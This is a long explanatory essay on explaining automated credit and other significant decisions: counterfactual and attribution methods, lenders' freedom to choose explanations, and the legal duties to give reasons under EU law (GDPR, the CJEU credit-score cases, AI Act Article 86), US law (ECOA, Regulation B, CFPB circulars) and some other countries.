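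Barocas and colleagues also question the assumption that the model stays the same. Lenders routinely retrain their models, and may have to because borrowers have acted on earlier explanations. Wachter and colleagues proposed that the law treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the stated change gets the loan even under a new model. The lender would then sometimes have to lend to applicants who seem too risky on newer evidence. The promise would also need to specify which other facts must stay the same.

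Other problems remain even when the model doesn't change. If two to four years in a job helps an applicant but five or more hurts her, she can stay too long while trying to improve her chances. A principal reason that reads "length of employment" would not tell her whether she needs more time in the job or less. Most methods also assume a yes-or-no decision, but lenders set interest rates too. An applicant who is told how to qualify for a loan at a high rate may never learn how to get a lower one.

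To recommend the most useful change to an applicant, a lender has to compare different kinds of change, such as working another year and earning more money. Barocas and colleagues object to basing this comparison on the spread of values in the training data. One lender's data might equate a year of work with $5,000 of extra income and another's with $10,000, but neither figure measures how hard either change would be for the applicant. A lender could ask about her health, family and plans to advise her better, but she might not want to share them. If it doesn't ask, it has to guess what is best for her, and it may choose whatever earns the lender the most.

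### When the lender and the applicant want different things

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) centres on the freedom to choose which explanation to give. Developers debugging their own model want the most informative explanation they can get, but a bank that has refused a loan has reason to prefer one the applicant cannot use against it. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so the bank can choose among many plausible explanations without falsifying any of them.

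They identify four things the bank controls: the explanation method, its settings, the exact shape of the model and the reference data. On German Credit, they found more than 100 counterfactuals for each applicant. Fewer than half of those that worked for a model made of decision trees also worked for a simple weighted model. In a small constructed example with two groups, comparing a person with everyone instead of with her own group moved almost all the attribution from one feature to another.

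In their view, having an outside examiner check the explanations would not solve the problem. She could check them only if she could run the model, and then she would do better to test its decisions for discrimination directly. Even with the source code and training data, she would have no correct explanation to compare with the bank's. They conclude that if society is unwilling to give institutions this much discretion, it should require interpretable models.

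Auditors or groups of applicants could pool their explanations and look for contradictions, but *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) proves limits on how well this can work. If each explanation applies only to people very similar to its recipient, few explanations overlap, and an auditor may need an enormous number to detect invented ones. The difficulty grows with the number of features. This result supports Bordt and colleagues, at least when the auditor sees only decisions and explanations.

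Another reply is to make the bank fix its choices in advance. *ExpProof* (2025) describes a cryptographic way to do this while keeping the model secret. The bank publicly commits to one model and one set of explanation settings. With each explanation, it supplies a proof that it used them correctly, which the customer can verify. This would stop a bank from switching methods for a troublesome applicant or substituting rules that make it look better.

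Logging the reference applicant would not stop the invented lender from choosing a convenient one beforehand. If it logged an applicant with high debt and used her every time, its records would be accurate, but debt would never appear in SHAP's explanations as a reason for refusal. Logging helps only if somebody else chooses the reference or can object to it. American law currently gives lenders some discretion over how they select reasons. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), the official commentary forbids leaving out a principal reason but does not require any one method of selection.

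The argument of Bordt and colleagues is strongest for attributions, because their amounts depend on conventions that nobody can check against the model. It is weaker for counterfactuals, since anyone who can run the model can check them. The bank can still choose which true counterfactual to send, but a rule could require it to test every recorded fact separately and list each one that would reverse the decision if changed. For the applicant to the invented lender, the list contains her debt and her late payment. For German Credit, it could contain at most 20 features, far fewer than 100 counterfactuals. The list would miss refusals that only a combination of changes can reverse.

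Their claim that explanations become useless once an examiner can run the model also applies better to the examiner than to the applicant. She still needs to know which entries affected her result. The lender partly shares that interest, since a false entry may lead it to reject an applicant who would have repaid. Their interests conflict much more when the explanation could expose discrimination.

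The lender could also let her, or someone acting for her, change the entries and see the new decision. She would then depend less on what the lender chose to tell her, but she would still have to trust that she was testing the model the lender had used to refuse her. A commitment like the one in *ExpProof* could help with that. But Barocas and colleagues warn that letting people explore many changes will eventually reveal the model, so a lender that wants to keep its model secret is unlikely to allow such testing voluntarily.

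## What must people be told under European Union law?

A lender that won't let applicants test its model may still have a legal duty to explain its decisions. In the European Union this duty comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 to almost every organisation that handles information about people. The newer AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation, with a start date of August 2026, but a refused applicant may not be able to rely on it for some time. Borrowers and people who work through apps have further rights under two directives that member states had to put into effect by late 2026.

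### Four articles and a recital

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A decision-maker that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person give their point of view, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

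The invented lender refuses everyone above 20 per cent without looking at the file. That practice is unlawful unless one of the exceptions covers it, even if the lender explains each refusal well.

Three other articles require organisations to give people information. Article 13 applies when an organisation collects data from the person herself, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when she asks what it holds. For decisions under Article 22, all three entitle her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to be told the decision's significance and expected consequences for her.

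Recital 71 lists an explanation of the decision among the safeguards people should have, but none of these four articles contains the word "explanation". Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but recitals are not legally binding on their own.

### Did the GDPR create a right to an explanation?

Lawyers disagreed for years about what this arrangement meant. In *Why a Right to Automated Decision-Making Explanation Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that people had only a right to be informed. The European Parliament had wanted the right to an explanation in the binding text, but the negotiators left it in the recital. Articles 13 and 14 apply when an organisation obtains the data, usually before it makes a decision, so the information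 can only describe how the system works in general. Article 15 uses the same words and should, on this view, mean the same thing. The applicant could then learn that the lender considers late payments, debt and employment, but not why it refused her.

In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017), Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if the person can use it, above all to contest the decision under Article 22. They also doubted that explaining a system is as separate from explaining a decision as their opponents assumed. The invented lender's table supports this doubt, because anyone with its eight rows and the applicant's record can look up her result. The distinction matters more for an opaque model with thirty features, because a description short enough for her to read would not let her work out her result.

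Opinion gradually moved towards Selbst and Powles. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, judged that the balance had shifted in favour of reading a right to explanation into the GDPR. But Dirutigliano and Baldini (2025) still read Articles 13 to 15 as giving mainly a right to information, not a substantive right to a detailed explanation. By then the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose readings of EU law bind national courts, had begun to settle the matter in two cases about credit scores.

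### When a score counts as the decision

The first case involved SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how the agency had calculated the score, SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

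The Court rejected that argument in December 2023. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The Court was worried about a gap in protection, because otherwise only the bank would owe an explanation, and banks generally don't know how an agency computes its scores. The judgment puts the duty on the agency, which has that information.

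The law is less clear when a person takes part in the decision. Suppose the invented lender sends borderline applicants to a loan officer. If the officer follows the score almost every time, the score probably still counts as the decision. If she often overrides it, the decision is no longer solely automated, and the applicant loses both the protection of Article 22 and the information that goes with it. Applicants cannot easily find out how often their officer overrides the score. Many decisions may be mixed in this way. In the Bank of England's survey of British finance, only a small share of the AI uses that involved automated decision-making were fully autonomous.

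### A refusal over ten euros a month

The second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract that would have cost her €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-assessment company, had calculated automatically that she was not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, claiming that a trade secret excused it from saying more, and lost in October 2019. The company had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the Austrian judges found that she could not understand from this how it had reached her score.

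The judgment became final, but CK still got nothing. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, although the company had sent her no further information. CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court asked an expert what the company would have to provide. The expert's minimum was a long one:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
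- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value the company gave her on each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the answer.

Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that her credit standing was very good, but the assessment behind the refusal had found that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month, so she had good reason to want to check the information. The Vienna court therefore asked the Court of Justice how much information the GDPR entitled her to, and whether she had to be able to verify it.

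### What the explanation has to contain

The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025, more than five years after CK's first victory, that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process works and of the result it produced for them. Its main argument, close to that of Selbst and Powles, was that people cannot effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it, so the right to information has to serve the rights in Article 22.

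The decision-maker has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. The person must be able to tell which of her data the system used, and the complexity of the calculation does not excuse the decision-maker from explaining it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because most people could not follow them. The Vienna expert's list would have been more useful to a statistician than to CK, and the Court departed from it on this point.

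The Court also suggested that a national court might find an explanation sufficient if it told the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is very close to a counterfactual explanation. Two of the three people who proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017 were Wachter and Mittelstadt, who had argued in the same year that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation. They proposed counterfactuals partly because companies could provide them without having to reveal the inner workings of their models.

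The invented lender could probably meet this standard with its two-sentence letter, which names both the late payment and the debt and says that the applicant would have got the loan with only one of them. But the sentence about debt might be enough on its own, because the Court did not specify which changes a decision-maker has to report. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each applicant in one credit dataset, so a real lender could have many to choose from.

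The opening words of Article 15 also entitle the applicant to a copy of her data, and the Court treats this copy, not the explanation, as the way to check whether the data are correct. If a stranger's late payment is in her file, she can find it and have it corrected even if the lender's letter mentions only debt. She would be wise to ask for both, because the copy shows her which data are false but not whether they affected the decision, while the explanation may show what affected the decision without revealing that the data were false.

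The words "actually applied" also in effect require the explanation to be faithful to the calculation. A lender that gave a plausible reason that played no part in the score would not be describing the procedure it used. An institution that has a language model write its letters without checking them against the calculation risks doing this. The phrase is harder to apply to SHAP, whose amounts accurately describe a comparison but depend on a reference applicant whom the lender selects. The judgment does not discuss methods of this kind.

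The Court concluded that CK could demand the profile the phone company had relied on if Dun & Bradstreet had never sent it to her. It also concluded that if this profile differed from the one she had seen, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it had produced the one the phone company used. The Vienna court had to decide the rest, because the Court of Justice interprets EU law but does not decide the dispute itself.

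### Trade secrets

Under Austrian law, a person generally had no right of access against a company such as Dun & Bradstreet if access would compromise a business or trade secret of the company or a third party. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR rules out such a provision, because the right of access must be weighed against secrecy case by case and a member state cannot decide the outcome in advance.

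A company that considers the information secret must now give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data, as the expert's list of scores might have done. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), summarises the procedure.

A company can no longer decide for itself whether its claim to secrecy is valid. The authority may still protect trade secrets by letting the applicant see only part of the material, but under Recital 63 of the GDPR, this protection should not lead to a refusal of all information.

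In many cases there may be little conflict between explaining a decision and protecting trade secrets. A lender that tells an applicant she would have got the loan with less debt reveals almost nothing about its formula. The conflict is greater when someone wants to know whether the explanation is true, as CK did. The Vienna court had asked whether a person must be able to verify the explanation herself, but the Court of Justice did not require this. An official may see the formula and the comparison scores while the applicant sees neither, so she depends on the authority having the time and skill to check them.

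### Who can ask for what under the AI Act?

Article 86 of the AI Act contains the right to an explanation. According to AlgoSoc, it was added with little attention while legislators argued about other parts of the law. The European Commission publishes the current wording on its AI Act Service Desk.

A person subject to a decision can ask for an explanation if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The wording refers to what she considers, so she should not have to prove the harm first.

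Under Article 86, a person affected by a decision has to ask the deployer, the institution that uses the system, for an explanation, whereas in SCHUFA the duty fell on the agency that computed the score. If CK's case arose under Article 86, CK would have to ask the phone company, which might know only that Dun & Bradstreet's score was too low.

Article 86 applies only to decisions based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. The list covers systems used in areas such as employment, education, law enforcement, migration, the courts and essential services, which include credit scoring. Article 86 excludes the listed systems that help run critical infrastructure. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it does not require the decision to be solely automated, so a loan applicant whose file went to an officer could also use it. Recital 171, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya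 reproduces in *Article 86*, is a little narrower and refers to decisions "based mainly" on the system's output. An officer who gave the score only slight weight might therefore owe no explanation.

She gets a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The first is valuable because she should learn from it how the loan officer used the score, but the second is vague. The invented lender might write, "Our system put your risk at 40 per cent, and we refuse anyone above 20." Those are arguably the main elements of its decision, but the applicant would learn nothing about her debt or the late payment. A court could well demand more, since an explanation has to be meaningful, but the article contains no equivalent of the GDPR's "logic involved" and does not clearly require the decision-maker to justify its rule.

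The right in Article 86 is still subject to two exceptions. EU or national law may restrict it, which could matter a great deal in policing and migration, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Someone refused by a fully automated decision would therefore normally use the GDPR. Article 86 adds most for job applicants, students and benefit claimants when an official makes the final decision after seeing a system's score.

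### Can anyone use Article 86 yet?

In July 2026 the EU postponed much of the AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) changes Article 113, which sets the Act's application dates, so that Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III apply to the systems in Annex III from 2 December 2027. Those sections contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the duties of the companies that build and use them, including risk management.

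Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amended Article 113 sets no special date for it, so it applies from the general date of 2 August 2026. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's guide to the changes, confirms that any provisions the new regulation did not postpone apply from that day. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gave the same date before the amendment. On this reading, a refused applicant can already ask for an explanation.

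A decision-maker has two possible replies. One is that no system is legally high-risk yet, because Article 86 concerns high-risk systems and the rules that classify them are among the postponed sections, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. This reply seems fairly weak, because Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and legislators could easily have postponed Article 86 too when they rewrote the timetable.

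The other, more serious reply rests on the amended Article 111(2). It says that the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market or in service before the postponed date in December 2027 "only if" the systems undergo significant changes in design from that date. Read literally, Article 86 would apply to no system in use today, and it would never apply to a lender that kept its system unchanged. Operators of systems intended for public authorities would have to comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

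An applicant could answer that the legislators intended a narrower grace period. Recital 39 of the amending regulation describes the grace period as giving providers enough time, and it discusses further sales of the same model without new certification. Explaining a decision doesn't require anyone to redesign or recertify a system. But Article 111(2) refers to the whole regulation and to operators, a term that includes institutions that use a system as well as those that build it. The decision-maker probably has the better argument on the wording, and the applicant on the purpose. Until a court rules, it is safer to rely on another law where one applies.

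Enforcement is also at an early stage. When the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed progress in the summer of 2026, several member states had not yet appointed authorities to supervise AI systems. Individuals may get help from consumer organisations, which have been able to bring collective actions under the AI Act since 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman. Such an action might be the quickest way to find out whether Article 86 already applies.

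### Borrowers and platform workers

Two directives give people in particular situations a clearer right. A directive requires member states to pass their own laws, so the exact wording varies by country.

| Law | Decisions it covers | What the person can obtain | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Solely automated decisions, including some credit scores | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | May 2018 |
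| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on a listed high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | August 2026, but disputable for existing systems |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit assessments that involve automated processing | An explanation of the assessment, a chance to respond and a review | 20 November 2026, through national law |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | Decisions that an automated system takes or supports | An explanation, a person to discuss it with and a review | 2 December 2026, through national law |

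The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive fits the invented lender best. Under Article 18(8), a borrower can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of how the lender assessed her creditworthiness, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can then give her view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the refusal. She has these rights if automated processing played a part, so she does not have to find out how closely a loan officer followed the score. The directive would have helped CK less, because an ordinary phone contract is usually not a credit agreement.

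The Platform Work Directive protects people who get work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. Dirutigliano and Baldini describe its Article 11 as a detailed right to human review that includes an explanation. A platform must name a contact person with whom the worker can discuss the facts and reasons behind a decision. If it restricts, suspends or closes her account, it must also give her written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If she asks for a review, it has two weeks to send a substantiated reply. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account.

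These two rights do not depend on how much human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22, which is the most awkward question in the GDPR. They also connect the explanation to a review, where the person can use what she has learned. Both are at most weeks old, so it is too early to know how lenders and platforms will apply them.

### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 under the GDPR for the kind of decision that the Platform Work Directive also addresses. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's system automatically blocked drivers' accounts temporarily when it detected possible fraud or when customers rated the drivers too low. If the low ratings continued, it deactivated the account permanently. Drivers could not earn money through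 Uber while their accounts were blocked.

The authority found that Uber had broken Article 22's prohibition on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers as much about those decisions as Article 13 requires. The events took place between 2018 and 2022, and Uber has since ended the practices. It has appealed against the fine, and no court has given a final ruling.

The human rights organisation Ligue des droits de l'Homme represented the 171 French drivers who complained to the French authority. The Dutch authority took over the complaints because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. CK had needed years of litigation to enforce one person's right to information about one score, whereas the drivers complained together, and an authority with investigative powers could establish how the system treated all of them. A fine does not repay lost income, so a driver who wants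 compensation has to claim it separately, and she may still need an explanation of what happened to her own account.

The case also shows why the choice between Articles 13 and 22 matters. If Uber had only failed to inform its drivers, it could have kept the system and written a better notice. But Article 22 can make the decision itself unlawful, however well the company explains it.

That protection may narrow. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package to simplify digital law. The new text would set out when solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. It would also specify that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The rights to human intervention and to contest the decision would remain.

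The part of the package about AI became law in July 2026 as Regulation 2026/1744, which does not amend the GDPR. The new Article 22 is in a separate proposal that has not passed, so the current wording still applies. If the proposal passed, the invented lender would find it easier to defend automatic refusals as necessary for its loan contracts. A platform in Uber's position could try the same argument under the GDPR, but the Platform Work Directive would still require a human to make any decision to close a driver's account.

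## What must people be told in the United States and other countries?

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before any of them used machine learning. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 prohibits discrimination in lending, and Congress added the duty to give reasons in 1976. Legislators expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain themselves. They also wanted refused applicants to be able to improve their credit or get a mistake corrected, which are roughly the purposes of recourse and contestation.

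The duty applies whether a person or a machine makes the decision, so American applicants avoid the hardest question in the GDPR. They get less in other respects, because a lender can satisfy the rule with a few words and the rule does not require it to reconsider the case.

### The adverse action notice

The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes and interprets. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* contains the rule on notices and the official commentary. A creditor must give notice when it takes "adverse action", which includes refusing an application, closing an account, worsening its terms or declining to raise a credit limit. The creditor has this duty even if another company computed the score, whereas in the SCHUFA case the EU's court placed the duty on the credit agency.

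The creditor has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. In a written notice, it must state the decision, give its name and address, describe the ban on discrimination and name the federal agency that supervises it. It must also either give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can have them if she asks within 60 days. An applicant who overlooks that offer may never learn why the creditor refused her.

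However, a creditor that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year may do all of this orally. A creditor also does not have to give reasons for turning down the original request if it offers a smaller loan and the applicant accepts.

### What makes a reason specific?

The reasons must be specific and must include the principal ones. The invented lender's applicant might get either of these letters:

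> We have refused your loan application. Our principal reasons are the late payment on your record and the amount of your debt.

> We have refused your application for a loan because you did not reach the qualifying score under our lending policy.

The first meets the rule on reasons, as long as the lender adds the standard details. The second does not, because citing internal policy or a failure to reach a qualifying score is expressly insufficient under Regulation B.

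The standard is modest, though. According to the commentary, a creditor need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so it may write "length of residence" even though "too short a period of residence" would be clearer. No fixed number of reasons is required, but according to the commentary, more than four are unlikely to help. The first letter would be lawful even though it doesn't tell the applicant that removing either fact would have got her the loan.

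The rule is stricter about accuracy. The reasons must describe factors the creditor actually considered or scored, even if those factors seem odd. The commentary gives "age of automobile" as an example. If the invented lender counted applications made after midnight against people, it would have to list the time of application whenever that was a principal reason, and could not substitute a more respectable one.

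One of the two methods that the commentary suggests for choosing reasons would produce a letter that mentions only the applicant's debt. That letter looks unlawful because it would leave out a principal reason, her late payment, which affected the result as much as her debt did.

Both methods look for the factors on which her score is furthest from an average, either among people who only just passed or among all applicants. On the lender's scorecard, which refuses anyone with six points or more, the people who only just pass have five, from a late payment and short employment. If the eight possible records are equally common among applicants, the comparison is:

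| Fact | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Gap | Average of all applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| High debt | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Short employment | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

She differs from people who just passed only in her debt, but her late payment comes first when she is compared with everyone. If that payment is actually a stranger's, she would learn about it only from the comparison with everyone. The two methods should usually differ less than this in practice, because a real scorecard has more factors and a more varied group of people just above the line.

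A lender must still give reasons when a loan officer is involved in the decision. If the officer makes the decision, the reasons must come from what she reviewed in the file. If a credit score is too close to the cutoff to settle the application and the officer then refuses it, the notice must draw on both the score and her assessment. Under the GDPR, however, the officer's involvement could take the decision outside Article 22.

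### The credit score's own key factors

A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), applies to anyone who takes adverse action because of a report from a credit bureau or similar agency. That includes employers, landlords and insurers as well as lenders. If they used a credit score, they must disclose the score and list the "key factors" that lowered it, in order of importance. The list can have at most four factors, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries about the person.

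The key factors behind a credit bureau's score can differ from the reasons for the lender's decision, which ECOA requires the lender to give. Suppose an applicant's score is low mainly because of old late payments, but the lender refuses her because she started her job last month. If she were told only the bureau's key factors, she would try to fix the wrong problem. Under the commentary, the lender therefore cannot give the key factors in place of its own reasons.

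The FCRA also entitles her to the bureau's name, a free copy of its report if she asks within 60 days, and a chance to dispute errors in it. The report would show a stranger's late payment that the bureau had listed as hers. It would not show one that a clerk had entered in the lender's own records, because it covers only the bureau's file. In the EU, she could also ask the lender for a copy of her data.

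### Two circulars on complex models

Neither law mentions machine learning, so in 2022 and 2023 the CFPB issued two circulars, or policy statements, on how the duty to give reasons applied to it. In Circular 2022-03, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the bureau concluded that a creditor may not use a complex algorithm if that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding its own model is no defence.

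The bureau wrote in an endnote that because post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, creditors must be able to validate the explanations' accuracy, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models". A lender that relied on SHAP would have had to take this requirement seriously, because the amounts SHAP assigns depend on the choice of reference applicant.

The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023), Circular 2023-03, concerned the checklist of common reasons on the bureau's sample forms. Creditors could not just tick the nearest item if it was inaccurate or too vague. If an algorithm rejected an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate explanation. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to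 name the type of shop or its location. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission accused a company called CompuCredit of cutting credit lines partly because customers used places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

Skadden (2024), a law firm, rightly pointed out that nothing on the sample forms was as specific as the location of a business. But a customer who reads "purchasing history" can't use it to change her behaviour or to notice that the purchases were someone else's, and Congress intended customers to be able to do both.

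### What remained after May 2025?

The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. In *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the CFPB's acting director, Russell Vought, gave three reasons. The bureau now wanted guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. It had less need of guidance because it was cutting back enforcement. Companies and consumers also had no strong claim to rely on guidance, since it does not bind anyone. Vought added that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final".

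The notice contained no specific objection to either circular on credit decisions. Vought wrote that many of the documents had interpreted statutes wrongly, but the examples concerned bank fees and advances on wages. *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), an entry in the library of the National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group, slightly overstates this by saying that the notice did not question the content of any document.

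The circulars had never created duties of their own. ECOA still requires lenders to give reasons, and Regulation B still requires that those reasons be specific, include the principal ones and describe the factors actually scored. The regulation makes no exception for opaque models. The main conclusion of the 2022 circular follows almost directly from these requirements, so a lender would be unwise to argue that its model is too complicated to explain.

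The more specific requirements are less secure. Without the circulars, a court would have to decide how much detail about a profession or a shop is enough, and whether a lender must validate its explanation method. Enforcement is also weaker, because the bureau has limited its work to what statutes require. Other federal regulators and state attorneys general can still act, and an applicant can sue the lender herself. But she would first have to suspect that the reasons in her letter were false, and the letter contains little she could use to check them.

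### The 2026 changes to Regulation B

In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B, and the changes took effect on 21 July. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) leaves the section on notices unchanged. It mainly removes the "effects test", under which a lender could break the law with a neutral rule that fell more heavily on a protected group, even if nobody intended it to.

Suppose the people who apply after midnight are mostly shift workers from one ethnic group. They could once have argued that counting the time of application was discriminatory in effect, and the lender would have needed a business reason for counting it. The bureau now holds that a neutral rule breaks ECOA only if someone designed or applied it as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic, intending to help or harm people on that basis. The lender must still give "time of application" as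 a reason if it was a principal one, so an applicant would know what had counted against her but might have no claim under ECOA.

She might still have a claim under other laws. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* says that state lending laws and the Fair Housing Act, which covers housing-related discrimination, may still prohibit unjustified effects. The rule is also being challenged in court. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued in Washington, D.C., in May 2026, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed a second suit in October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether ECOA covers unintended effects.

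Under a separate rule of May 2026, small-business lenders no longer have to tell regulators why they refused applicants, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. Regulators could have used those reports to look for patterns that can't be seen in a single notice.

### California's rules on automated decisions

Outside credit, no general federal law gives Americans a right to an explanation, but some states have begun to fill the gap. Colorado passed laws on automated decisions in 2024 and 2026. California's privacy agency issued regulations that took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on those decisions.

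A significant decision is one about lending, housing, education, work or healthcare. The rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. A decision falls outside the rules only if a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information and has authority to change the result. This standard for human review is more precise than anything in Article 22 of the GDPR, and an official who approves scores without examining them would not meet it.

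Businesses must tell people beforehand that they use such a system and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. A business can refuse an opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Afterwards, a person can ask how the system processed her information to produce its output and how the business used that output. The business may withhold trade secrets, and unlike in the EU, it does not have to give them to an authority that would weigh the competing interests.

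The rules may do little for a refused borrower, even though they mention lending. California's privacy law exempts personal information that a federal financial privacy law already covers, including most of what a bank collects from loan applicants. The rules should matter more to tenants, patients, students and job applicants.

### Houston's teacher scores

People can challenge a government agency's decision about them under the US Constitution, which forbids the state to take away a person's liberty or property without due process. Public employees with a contract or tenure usually have a property interest in their jobs. Houston's school district used scores from a private company, SAS, to decide which teachers to dismiss. The scores estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. SAS kept its formula and code secret, even from the district, and the teachers' union sued.

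In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let the due-process claim go to trial. The teachers had some general information about the method but not enough to recalculate their scores, and their expert could not recalculate them either. A teacher could therefore have lost her job because of a typing mistake or a fault in the code that nobody noticed. Correcting a mistake was also difficult, because a new analysis could change every other teacher's score.

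The district argued that it could not disclose SAS's trade secrets. The judge accepted that the company could keep them secret, but suggested that the remedy would then be to overturn the policy of using secret scores for such decisions. The case was settled before a verdict, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on these scores as long as the teachers could not verify them.

CK, the Austrian phone customer, had also wanted to check her score, but the EU's court did not grant her that. The Houston judge treated the teachers' inability to check their scores as the core of the problem. But the ruling binds no other court, and due process does not apply to private lenders. The judge also rejected the teachers' argument that the scores were too unreliable to use, because a government policy needs only a rational basis. A year earlier, in *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's highest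 court had allowed the use of a secret risk score at sentencing.

### Britain, Canada, the Council of Europe and South Korea

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, an organisation may generally make significant decisions by machine alone if it provides safeguards. It must give the person information about the decision and let them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. These safeguards apply when there was no "meaningful" human involvement, so an organisation should not be able to avoid them by having someone merely sign off on the decision. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The European Commission has proposed a similar change for the EU.

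Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments but not private companies. It covers systems that support an official's decision as well as those that make it. The required explanation becomes more detailed as the system's potential impact rises. At the higher impact levels, a person denied a benefit should learn the system's role, the criteria it applied and the principal factors behind the result. The department must also justify the decision. These requirements come closer than any American rule to the normative explanation that Kolářová and Schmude want. However, the directive is government policy, not a statute, and it relies on whatever appeals already exist.

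Convention 108 is a data protection treaty of the Council of Europe, a 46-country organisation separate from the EU. Its modernised version, adopted in 2018, gives people the right to learn the reasoning behind data processing when the results are applied to them. Under its explanatory report, for example, people whose credit is scored should be able to learn the logic that led to a yes or no. This right applies whether or not a decision is fully automated, but a related right to have one's views considered applies only to fully automated decisions. The modernised version needs 38 ratifications to enter into force and did not have them by the end of 2025.

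Since March 2024, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act has let people ask for an explanation of fully automated decisions, and in some cases refuse them, if the decisions significantly affect their rights or duties. The country's credit information law is more specific. People whom a lender or credit agency has evaluated automatically can ask for the result, the main criteria and an outline of the data used. They can then submit information in their favour, or have false data corrected and the evaluation run again.

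| Law | Trigger | What the person can learn | What she can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
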